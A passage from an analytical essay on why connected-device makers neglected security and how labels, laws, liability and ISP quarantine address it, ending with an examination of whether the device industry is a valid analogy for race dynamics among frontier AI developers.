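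### Jo's model

Jo's draft also contains a model of why more competitors might mean less security. In it, n companies offer a free product that everyone needs. Each company i chooses a security level s and earns revenue a per user. Some users are loyal and never switch. A share b of all users is loyal to company i, and B is the total share of loyal users across all companies. The rest choose in proportion to security, so a company that provides a third of the total security gets a third of them. Security costs a company φs²/2, where φ sets how expensive it is.

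Each company raises its security until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. When all the companies have the same security level s, a small increase ε wins a company an extra share of ε × (n − 1)/(n²s) of the users who can switch. The extra revenue is a × (1 − B) times that share, and the extra cost is φs × ε. Setting the two equal gives the level that every company chooses:

s* = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

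The table uses a/φ = 1. The first column of results assumes that every user reacts to security, and the second assumes that only a quarter do.

| Companies | B = 0 | B = 0.75 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |

A monopolist provides no security because its users have nowhere else to go. Adding a second company creates a reason to invest in security. Each additional company then reduces the reward for investing, because a small company in a crowded market wins fewer extra users with the same improvement.

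This model does not include timing, so companies in it cannot rush, yet security still falls as more of them join the market. Showing that device markets with more competitors had worse security would therefore not prove that a race was the cause.

For connected devices, B can stand for the share of buyers who don't react to security, because they can't see it or because the harm falls on others. Going from two companies to twenty cuts security from 0.50 to 0.22. Keeping two companies but making three quarters of buyers indifferent cuts it almost as much, to 0.25. If no buyer reacts, security is zero however many companies there are. The market Schneier described, in which buyers cared only about price and features, is close to this last case.

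### How much each cause explains

Hidden quality and the externality are the best-supported explanations. Together they remove nearly all the reward for security, even in a market without deadlines. They also explain why manufacturers left out protections that cost almost nothing. Forescout found that factory logins were becoming less common in the routers it studied, and a login is one of the few parts of a device's security that a buyer can notice. That fits hidden quality, although laws against universal passwords could also explain the decline.

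There is strong evidence that shared suppliers spread the same weaknesses across competing brands and kept them in use for years. This doesn't explain why the suppliers' software was weak or why so few makers asked for better. A likely reason for both is that buyers didn't reward security.

Lack of skill explains the insecurity moderately well if it means that nobody at the company was responsible for checking. It is less convincing if it means that makers didn't know how to secure their devices. Thompson stressed that these were not startups or companies new to technology, and Ubiquiti once had the protections and later lost them.

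Thin margins probably explain small teams and short support periods, but not missing security settings that take a day to turn on. CITL also found major losses of protection in access points that businesses buy in bulk.

On this evidence, the race to market is at most a contributing cause. It plausibly explains why makers neglected slow work, such as building an update system or testing firmware thoroughly. It is a poor explanation for universal passwords and missing compiler settings, and it would lead us to expect makers to catch up later, which they did not. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A defensible version is that haste worsened existing neglect by an amount nobody has measured.

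The lack of an accountable seller explains little of the insecurity in well-known brands' devices. It may matter much more for anonymous brands, but CITL could study only makers that publish their firmware, so its data doesn't include the companies that disappear after delivery.

Comparing router launches could show how much racing affects security. Every few years, a new Wi-Fi standard comes out and router makers hurry to release the first compatible models. Among routers with the same chip, the same supplier software and similar prices, researchers could compare those launched within weeks of a rival's model with those launched when no rival was close. They would check the first firmware for protections, factory passwords and a working update system, then check again a year later. If racing is a major cause of insecurity, the hurried models should be clearly less secure at launch. To test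 at the same time whether security suffers because buyers can't see it, the researchers could publish security scores for a randomly chosen half of the models and see which makers improved.

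## Voluntary codes and security labels for devices

Several governments tried to persuade device makers to improve security before trying to compel them. A voluntary code lists good practices and asks makers to follow them, which helps if makers neglected security because they didn't know what to do. If they neglected it because buyers couldn't see it, a label helps by showing which products meet a standard. Neither measure makes sellers pay for harm to third parties, such as the owner of a website knocked offline by hijacked cameras.

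### The British code of 2018

In October 2018 the British government published its Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security, which contained 13 guidelines. The code prioritized the first three: have no universal default passwords, give people a public way to report flaws, and keep the software updated. Two companies, HP and Centrica Hive, had committed to the code when it came out.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. British officials later chose the same route for their AI security code. According to a UK government trade notice, *Mutual recognition agreement with Japan and Singapore to simplify compliance*, EN 303 645 is now the basis for Britain's device law and the security labels of Japan and Singapore.

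Governments adopted the code faster than device makers put it into practice. Each year the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked the websites of more than 300 device companies for the second of the three priorities, a public way to report flaws. Fewer than one in ten companies had one in 2018, and nearly one in five did in 2020. The share had roughly doubled, but publishing a contact address was one of the easiest things the code asked for, and about four in five companies still hadn't done it. By then they very likely knew of the code. Some of those that did comply may also have been preparing for a law, since ministers had begun consulting on one in 2019.

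That consultation offered three options: shops would be allowed to sell only devices that carried a security label, only devices that met the first three guidelines, or only devices that met all 13. The government at first preferred the label, but in 2020 it chose the three guidelines, which became the core of the law that followed. When ministers introduced the bill in 2021, they argued that only one manufacturer in five had appropriate security measures in place, while people overwhelmingly assume connected products are secure. Buyers who assume this have no reason to look for a label.

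### Singapore's four levels

Singapore began labelling devices in 2020 and has gone further with labels than most countries. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme awards one to four asterisks, and a product has to pass the lower levels before reaching a higher one. The requirements below come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. The first two levels rely on the maker's own declaration, according to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine.

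| Level | What the product needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal password, security updates, a way to report flaws | The maker |
| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | The maker |
| 3 | Security work throughout development, and no known critical weakness or malware in the software | A laboratory, with automated analysis of the binaries |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | A laboratory, by trying to break in |

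Level 3 is therefore the first level at which an outsider examines the software, as CITL did in its firmware study. A maker could truthfully declare that a device meets Level 1 even if it had none of the compiler protections that CITL looked for.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had received a label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). That total overstates voluntary demand, because home routers must have at least a Level 1 label to be sold in Singapore. The agency's public list, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, included only 516 products that month, possibly because labels expire after three years. The ten newest entries were all routers, nine from Asus at Level 2 and one from TP-Link at Level 1. Ten labels issued over two days are not a fair sample, but they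 show that Asus went beyond the legal minimum for nine routers, though Level 2 requires no laboratory test.

Meanwhile, the government has relied more on mandatory requirements. It plans to require Level 2 for home routers by the end of 2027, because Level 1 doesn't protect against attacks on weak encryption, authentication or data storage. The ministry also noted that more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, were found in a global botnet in 2025. It didn't report how many had labels, so this isn't evidence that labelled routers failed. In a written answer to Parliament, *MDDI’s response to PQ on Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements of Consumer Ip Cameras* (2026), the ministry said it was reviewing whether internet cameras should need an assessment too.

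Other countries' schemes are now linked to Singapore's. The Singaporean agency treats a German label as equal to Level 2 and South Korea's basic certificate as equal to Level 3. Compliance with the British law counts as Level 1, so the lowest level of Singapore's voluntary label is roughly the legal minimum in Britain. Finland became the first partner in 2021 but ended its own label on 31 July 2025, according to the agency's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). The European Union's first compulsory security requirements for wireless devices took effect the next day, according to Finland's national cyber security centre, Kyberturvallisuuskeskus. The timing suggests that the law made the label less useful, though Finland may have had other reasons for ending it.

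### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark, a US security label for connected devices, in July 2023, but more than three years later no product carries it yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set it up as a voluntary programme in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The label combines a logo with a QR code that links to a public registry, which should tell shoppers, among other things, how long the maker will support the product. Nearly 89% of the product pages that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff checked in 2024 did not give this information.

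Private organisations called label administrators are to decide which products qualify. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends the security standards and tests. UL Solutions, a large American testing company, was the first lead administrator. In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, and UL stepped down on 19 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC announced that the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that already certified connected devices, would replace UL (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

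Naming a new leader didn't restart the labelling programme. In August the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators, but it explains in its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), that they can't approve products yet. They must first sign a trademark agreement and obtain accreditation for the programme, which they can't get until the FCC has settled the standards and tests. UL had submitted recommendations before it left. At the end of October the security requirements, tests and registry were still unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*.

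That month the FCC put one of its commissioners, Olivia Trusty, in charge of the launch. Langan (2026), in *FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty to Lead Cyber Trust Mark Launch*, reported her saying that "the average shopper cannot be expected to examine a product's software", which is almost exactly the hidden-quality argument for a label. She hopes to have labelled products in shops within a year.

*FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the FCC is asking for comments on the label's design, on checks after sale and on what to do about products that break the rules. Makers would have to renew their certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) puts the comment deadline at 23 December and adds that baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products might face more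 frequent checks. A break-in to one of these products can hurt the household that owns it, but attackers can launch a flooding attack just as well from a router.

Two features of the programme could keep participation low even after it opens. The FCC provides no money, so the administrators have to share the lead administrator's costs before anyone knows how many makers will apply. The FCC also declined to protect participants from lawsuits, so Wiley advises makers to weigh any advantage in the shops against the risk of making public statements about their security. Makers can avoid that risk by staying out of the programme.

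### Whether buyers respond

Most of the evidence that buyers want labels comes from hypothetical purchases. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) had people choose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, functions and label. People were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay the most for premium functions, but with two of the labels they would pay just as much for security.

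In *Security Update Labels* (2020), Morgner and colleagues tested a label that gives the date until which the maker guarantees updates. More than 1,400 people chose between products with several features in a conjoint analysis, which calculates how much each feature affects the choices. The guarantee accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, depending on how risky people thought that kind of product was. How quickly the maker promised to patch a flaw accounted for another 7% to 25%. For the products that seemed riskiest, the guarantee mattered twice as much as other important features.

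Those percentages depend on the options the researchers offered. If the prices in the experiment had varied more, price would have looked more important and updates less so. People answering a survey can also choose the safer camera without paying for it, and some choose the answer that makes them look responsible.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) dealt with part of this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* They recruited 180 people online and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants would still pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. The largest premium was for cloud storage that didn't identify the owner. The smallest was for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), mainly because participants found it a nuisance. They valued data privacy more than a stronger login,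 although Mirai spread through weak logins.

None of the three studies compared sales in real shops before and after a label appeared. Participants also had the label in front of them, whereas a shopper would have to notice the Cyber Trust Mark, scan it and read the result. Based on these studies, some people would probably pay extra for a labelled device, but we can't tell how much sales would change. The premiums probably reflect buyers' worry about their own homes more than concern for strangers.

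### The case for leaving it to the market

Ian Adams and Joe Kane of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in The Hill's *Securing the internet of things means using markets, not mandates* that private companies would fix the problem better than governments. Their strongest point is that makers have to patch flaws quickly, while approval before sale often delays medical devices by more than 20 months. They also argued that governments can't tell whether extra security is worth its cost, because they don't make a profit or a loss on it. Personal computers and smartphones started out insecure too, and in their view improved because manufacturers learned, not because regulators intervened.

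The delay is a good argument against having officials approve each update, but a ban on universal passwords doesn't require such approval. The comparison with computers and phones is a weaker argument, because makers of cheap cameras have much thinner margins and their customers suffer less when security fails.

Adams and Kane looked to two private remedies, device registries and insurance. The registries, run by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, check a device's identity and control what it can connect to. Google closed its registry in 2023, so makers that relied on it had to move their devices elsewhere. An insurer that pays for break-ins has a reason to inspect its clients, insist on updates and good passwords, and check again at each annual renewal. That could work well for a hospital with thousands of connected devices. But an insurer covers losses its client would otherwise have to pay,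 and the owner of a hijacked camera pays nothing to the website the camera attacks, so a household insurer has no loss to cover and no reason to check the camera.

In private certification, the maker pays the certifier and can choose a lenient one. Some certificates cover a company's paperwork rather than its product, and a reader commenting on Schneier's *IoT Cybersecurity* (2017) joked that under some quality standards, a company could certify a concrete life preserver.

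Government purchasing is the most promising of these remedies, because a large buyer can afford to test what it buys. Schneier's essay described a 2017 Senate bill, which he had helped draft, that set minimum standards for any connected device the US government bought. Makers would have to patch their devices promptly and sell them without known vulnerabilities or default passwords that the owner couldn't change. He put the bill's chances at zero. It failed, but Congress passed an IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act in 2020. If a maker sells the same router to agencies and households, both get the safer firmware. But makers of the cheapest cameras and TV boxes sell little to the government, so they have less reason to meet its standards.

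Schneier's broader objection was that sellers don't compete on safety when buyers can't tell products apart. A trustworthy label lets buyers tell them apart, but it may mostly attract makers who are already careful. In the earlier router example, a secure router costs $20 more to make than an insecure one. Suppose certification adds $5 per router. A maker that already builds secure routers will apply if buyers pay more than $5 extra for the label. A careless maker has to spend $25 more per router to earn the label honestly, so it will improve only if buyers pay more than $25 extra. If the premium is between $5 and $25, the label goes to routers that were already secure.

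A voluntary label does some good even if only careful makers adopt it, because they can charge for their work and stay in business. But the worst products don't change. If makers certify themselves and nobody checks, a careless maker can also claim the label for $5 and charge the higher price, and buyers soon have no reason to trust it. To keep careless makers from opting out, Morgner and colleagues proposed making the label compulsory, so that a maker that guarantees no updates would have to print that on the box.

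### Would a label have stopped Mirai?

Suppose a label like Singapore's Level 1 had existed for years before 2016 and every buyer had read it. Its requirement was the right one, because most of Mirai's guesses at factory logins would have failed if every device had met it.

However, even a buyer fully informed by a label might choose the cheaper, less secure product. In the earlier camera example, a separate password cost 20 cents and saved the owner only 5. Fear of being watched through the camera might have changed the outcome, and buyers who paid 20 cents to protect their own privacy would have unintentionally protected Mirai's victims too. That motive is much weaker for a router, and many households get theirs from an internet provider without ever seeing the packaging.

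The US mark covers only products that can transmit by radio, so it would have missed devices such as video recorders that connect only by cable. A label used in one country would also have done little about the infected devices in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam unless makers had changed the firmware they sold everywhere. A password rule would not have prevented the November 2016 peak, which came from a router flaw.

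Even a very successful label would have left a serious botnet. If four fifths of the vulnerable devices had been replaced by labelled devices with unique passwords, Mirai would have had about 60,000 devices in September 2016 instead of 300,000. If attack traffic fell in proportion, the attack on Krebs's website would have dropped from 623 gigabits per second to about 125, still seven times the average of earlier attacks on the site.

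## Legal minimum requirements, update duties and liability

Careless makers can ignore a voluntary label and keep selling, but a legal minimum applies to them too, because nobody may sell a device that falls short of it.

### How a minimum changes a race

Suppose two router makers each expect to sell 100,000 units at a profit of $20 per unit, and a proper security test takes a month. If one skips the test, it launches first and takes 20,000 sales from the other, gaining $400,000. If both skip it, each still sells 100,000 units, but the routers are worse. A law against selling untested routers removes the $400,000 gain, while the companies can still compete on everything else, including price, range, design and how quickly they finish the test.

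This works only if breaking the law costs more, on average, than it earns. With a fine of $10 million, the regulator would have to catch and fine more than 4% of those who skip the test.

A legal minimum can also help where there is no race. In the earlier camera example, a maker without rivals lost at least $150,000 by giving each camera its own password. A password rule makes it do so despite the loss. So even a very successful device law would not show that racing had caused the neglect of security.

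Makers' responses to such a law are slightly better evidence. Companies in a race to the bottom should welcome a rule that also binds their rivals. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), found that industry representatives strongly supported baseline requirements for devices. But only 33 of the 394 makers on the researchers' list took part, and some companies were reluctant because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. The makers that took part may have been those a law would harm least.

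### Password rules in California and Britain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), known as SB-327, has required manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features since 1 January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, a different factory password on every unit counts as a reasonable feature, as does a setup step that makes the owner create a new login before first use.

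As enacted, SB-327 does not require updates or set a fine. Only California's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce it, so neither a camera's owner nor the victim of a flooding attack can sue under it. It exempts companies that buy finished devices and put their brand on them. If a California shop orders ready-made cameras from a factory in Shenzhen and prints its own name on the box, the duty falls on the factory, and a California prosecutor would struggle to enforce it there.

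Britain's law has applied since 29 April 2024 and goes further. *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime*, published by the UK government, sets out three duties, which match the priorities of the 2018 voluntary code. First, each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one. Makers can't number the passwords in sequence, or base them on serial numbers without proper encryption, because an attacker who bought one camera could then work out the logins of the others. Second, makers must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how quickly they will respond. Third, they must state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date.

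Importers and shops have duties too, and may not sell a device without the maker's statement of compliance. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues after the deadline for paying. But makers write the statement themselves, and InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that no outside organisation has to test the product.

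The law also sets no minimum length of support. A maker that promises one year of updates complies if it publishes the end date. Which? checked brands within days of the law taking effect and found some offering just a year (*How long will your smart tech last?*). Buyers can therefore see how long support will last, but the law doesn't make it last longer.

Australia has since copied the British approach. Its Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices and consumer grade rules* describes almost the same three duties, which apply to devices made from 4 March 2026.

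### Europe's duty to keep devices updated

In 2017, Schneier saw no willingness in Washington to regulate, but he thought the European Union might pass a device security law in about five years. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act seven years later, in October 2024. It covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, except products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices.

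The law as adopted takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must supply their products with secure default settings. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out.

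The Act also requires makers to supply security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A router that people typically keep for eight years should therefore get eight years of updates. The fine for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

One requirement addresses the externality directly by obliging makers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks. A camera that attackers can easily use in a flooding attack would do badly on this requirement even if its owner never noticed anything wrong. SB-327, by contrast, defines security as protecting the device and the information on it.

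Makers can assess most products themselves, but makers of routers, security cameras and baby monitors, among others, need an outside assessment unless they follow approved European standards. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that those standards were still drafts in January 2026. The experts consulted for the paper, some of whom had helped write the standards, did not agree on what makers would have to do about reports of flaws.

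### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member country has to write into its own law, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Failing to supply a necessary security update can count as a defect, and the maker's liability isn't reduced if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

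This could matter a lot for a smart lock that lets in a burglar or a heater that a hacker turns up until it starts a fire. It does much less about botnets, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data. A business that loses sales because a botnet takes its website offline cannot claim under the directive, although it might have a claim under other national laws.

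In the camera example, the owners lost $50,000, while separate passwords would have cost the maker $200,000. Even if the directive made the maker pay for the owners' entire loss, the maker would still save money by keeping the universal password. A legal minimum can require separate passwords without anyone having to prove whose camera harmed whom.

### The American ban on foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a very different minimum when it added foreign-made consumer routers to a list of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC cited dependence on foreign supply and the danger of cyberattacks. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale in the United States, but models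 that were already approved can stay on sale.

The ban depends on where a router is made, regardless of how secure it is. Almost all consumer routers are made abroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, 2026), so American brands need exemptions too. Netgear got one, and in September the Taiwanese company Asus received permission to introduce new foreign-made models until 6 March 2028. Oberoi (2026), in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*, adds that applicants must disclose their supply chains and ownership, and that TP-Link still had no approval.

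Knowing who owns a company and where its parts come from could help guard against a deliberate backdoor. It would not have revealed the missing protections in the firmware studies, where the Californian brands Netgear and Linksys were among the makers that did badly.

The ban also nearly made security worse. Putting a router on the list blocked software changes, including security patches, to models already approved. The FCC suspended that restriction until 1 March 2027. On 8 May it extended the suspension until at least 1 January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026). Without these waivers, the FCC would have ended support for nearly every router in American homes, even if the makers were willing to continue it.

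### Are more makers accepting reports of flaws?

The longest-running measurement covers the second British duty, which is to provide a public way to report flaws. The consultancy Copper Horse checks makers' websites every year on behalf of the IoT Security Foundation. Its latest survey, by Panesar and colleagues, covers 491 makers around the world.

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Change in percentage points |
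|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | +3.6 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | +5.6 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | +2.7 |
| 2022 | 27.1% | +5.5 |
| 2023 | 24.0% | −3.1 |
| 2024 | 35.6% | +11.6 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | +4.9 |

The biggest rise came in 2024, the year the British law took effect, but Panesar and colleagues see no long-run acceleration. Between 2018 and 2022, the share grew by about 4.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 40.2% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure.

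The share fell in 2023 because the researchers had just added many makers to the survey, and the newcomers brought the average down. If we start from that larger group, the share rose by 16.5 points in two years, nearly twice the earlier pace. The law may well have helped, but this comparison depends on how we treat the year before it came in.

New entrants are less likely to have a way for people to report flaws. Of the 68 makers that the researchers added in 2025, only 16 (24%) had one, compared with 43% of the rest. The type of product matters even more. About four in five makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment accept reports, but only a third of makers of home security products do.

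The researchers also checked the makers of popular devices at large retailers. The figures for these makers are much higher, which suggests that the worst makers account for a smaller share of sales than of companies.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

At three British retailers, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, every maker in the 2025 sample offered a way to report flaws. Moor (2026), the managing director of the IoT Security Foundation, called this "the direct impact" of the British law. Britain has the highest share of such makers, but the United States, which had no such law, improved by far the most.

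Makers usually publish one reporting policy for the whole world, so a British law could raise the American figure too. A change in method probably also explains part of the rise. In 2025 the researchers capped the sample at 15 makers per retailer, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 makers to 15 and may have left out its more obscure brands. The law had already taken effect before the 2024 survey, so the table does not compare figures from before and after the law.

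A contact page doesn't make a device harder to hijack, and none of these surveys tested passwords. Kumar and colleagues scanned home networks in December 2018, before the Californian and British laws took effect, so a researcher could use their data as a baseline, repeat the scan, and compare models released before and after each law. If universal passwords became rarer only on the new models, and sooner in Britain than in similar countries without a law, that would be good evidence that the law worked. A fall in botnet attacks would be weaker evidence, because attackers use devices worldwide and change their methods.

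### Compliance and enforcement in Britain

Many makers were not ready for the British law, even though ministers had begun consulting on it five years earlier. In the DSIT survey, which ended just before the law took effect, 52% of the 33 makers said all their products met the password rule, 58% said so for the reporting contact, and 27% for the support period. The researchers also checked 70 companies' public information and found that 46% met the password rule at least partly.

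Checks in the law's first days gave worse results. The testing company SafeShark found that 92 of the 124 products it checked failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only a quarter of the product websites gave a support date in the required form. SafeShark has a commercial interest in bad results, but Which? also found problems. It surveyed more than 120 brands and found that 23% had published no support policy, according to STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*. These early figures don't measure how far makers have improved since.

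The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law, and describes its approach as "pragmatic and proportionate" on the UK government's *Regulations* page on device security. OPSS listed 15 formal enforcement actions for April to September 2025, mostly over glass and plywood for buildings, and another five for the six months to March 2026. None of the 20 was under the device security law. The closest case was a ban on a network cable that had failed a fire test.

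These lists leave out the letters and advice that regulators also use to persuade companies, and leniency is reasonable while a law is new. But a maker deciding in 2026 whether to comply could look back on a full year with no published penalties. In the router example, a $10 million fine stopped deterring makers once the chance of paying it fell below 4%, and a maker could easily think its own chance was lower than that.

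### Costs and box-ticking

Legal requirements can burden small makers more than large ones. If legal advice, testing and paperwork cost $50,000 for each model, that adds 5 cents per unit for a maker that sells a million and $10 for one that sells 5,000. In the DSIT survey, 21 of 31 makers had taken legal advice, and 16 had paid or planned to pay for outside testing that the law doesn't require.

Much of this cost seems to come from uncertainty rather than from the security work. DSIT found that makers considered the requirements straightforward, apart from stating a support period, which is hard when the maker depends on suppliers around the world. But they weren't sure whether the law covered some products, such as those that reach the internet only through another device's Bluetooth connection. Clearer guidance would help small makers without lowering the standard. The EU doesn't fine small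 companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Exempting them from password rules would be a mistake, because an attacker can use a small maker's camera as easily as a large maker's.

A reader who commented on Schneier's 2017 essay argued that regulators can require only what most people can afford, which is why a Mercedes is safer than a cheap Hyundai that meets every regulation. This is a fair objection to requiring ten years of updates, which could noticeably raise the price of a $30 camera, but a poor one to requiring a password that costs 20 cents.

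Other critics worry that makers will do only enough to appear compliant. Panesar and colleagues found that new reporting policies were often hard to find, and some were in the legal section of a maker's website. The barbecue maker Weber apparently adopted its policy because of laws like Britain's. It met the recommended response times for only 33% of the reports it received through one popular service, and the fitness company Peloton met them for 11%. Tefal prints the address of its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

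This criticism applies less to the password rule. Even if a maker complies reluctantly, giving each unit its own strong password stops Mirai's list of factory logins from working on those units. But a reporting contact helps only if someone reads the messages and fixes the flaws. Minimum requirements are therefore most reliable when an inspector can check them on the product itself. To enforce a duty to handle reports well, an inspector has to follow some reports through to the patch.

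### Sellers beyond reach

Some sellers have no address in the country where their devices end up. In the first two days of the British law, Which? checked 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu. It judged that 248 of them (88%) broke the rule on support periods (*Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*), far worse than the 23% in its survey of brands. Amazon's British site also had the lowest score of any retailer that Panesar and colleagues checked in 2025, at 9 makers out of 15.

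On Walmart's website, the same researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand. Another device carried the brand Teewix, whose website appeared to sell trousers and has since gone offline. A fine of £10 million does little to deter a company that can disappear and return under another name.

The marketplace is easier to reach than the seller. Four of the 20 OPSS actions concerned toys from online marketplace sellers based in China, and in each case the marketplace removed the listing. The regulator could seek the same result for cameras that have universal passwords. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS Delivery Report 2025-2026* describes how the regulator already buys products online for testing. Removing one listing doesn't stop the seller from posting another, so marketplaces would also need to check sellers before letting them list anything.

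The EU's liability directive takes a similar approach. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the maker's representative in the EU, and if there is neither, against the company that stores and ships the product. This gives those companies a reason to ask who made the device before they handle it.

### Devices already in homes

Laws about new devices work slowly, because people keep routers and cameras for years and neither the British nor the EU law requires anyone to replace devices already in use. The British rules cover everything on sale, including stock made before the law, and makers warned that they might have to scrap some of it. The EU law instead exempts units that reach the market before 11 December 2027 from its main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but makers must still report attacks on them.

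Internet providers can do something about those cameras, since they can see which customers' connections are sending attack traffic. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) tested this with a Dutch provider and 220 customers with Mirai-infected devices. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", which cut them off from most of the internet and showed them a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Others got the same kind of warning only by email, and a control group got no warning.

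Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection. Between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and on two other networks where nobody warned the customers. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so many of these owners probably cleaned theirs by accident. The quarantine therefore added between 18 and 34 percentage points to the cleanup rate. The emails made no measurable difference compared with no warning.

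Only 5% of the customers who got rid of the infection were reinfected within five months, although vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. The researchers considered several explanations for this difference and found none satisfactory. In interviews, they learned that many customers had misunderstood the problem, and some had run antivirus software on a computer to clean a camera. Quarantine still worked, perhaps because it got people to do something, such as unplugging the device.

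Providers have little reason to quarantine infected customers on a large scale. They pay for the support calls and risk losing annoyed customers to rivals that don't quarantine, while most of the benefit goes to attack targets on other networks. The same externality made camera makers neglect passwords. Requiring all providers to quarantine infected customers would remove the rivals' advantage, and it would reach old devices that no product law covers.

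## How far frontier AI resembles connected devices

Premise 3 is that the pressure to ship early, which supposedly made camera makers careless, also acts on frontier AI developers. Cameras and AI models both run software, connect to the internet, and are sold around the world. But these similarities support the premise only if they help explain why device makers neglected security.

### When one industry is evidence about another

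The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example of an irrelevant similarity. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that something might live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely now that it is frozen. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so ancient Mars was more likely to have had life.

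The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. In the familiar case, a causal link must connect the shared features to the feature we want to predict. We must have no strong reason to deny that the same kind of link could exist in the new case, and the new case must not have been shown to lack a feature essential to that link. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

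These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Whether a difference is essential also depends on what we want to infer. The philosopher Paul Bartha later proposed a version that allows for this. In his version, we spell out the connection in the familiar case and then check that the new case has every critical part of it.

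Premise 3 holds only if racing lowered security in the device industry, the conditions that allowed this also exist in AI, and nothing in AI blocks the effect. The first requirement is doubtful because racing was at most a contributing cause of insecure devices.

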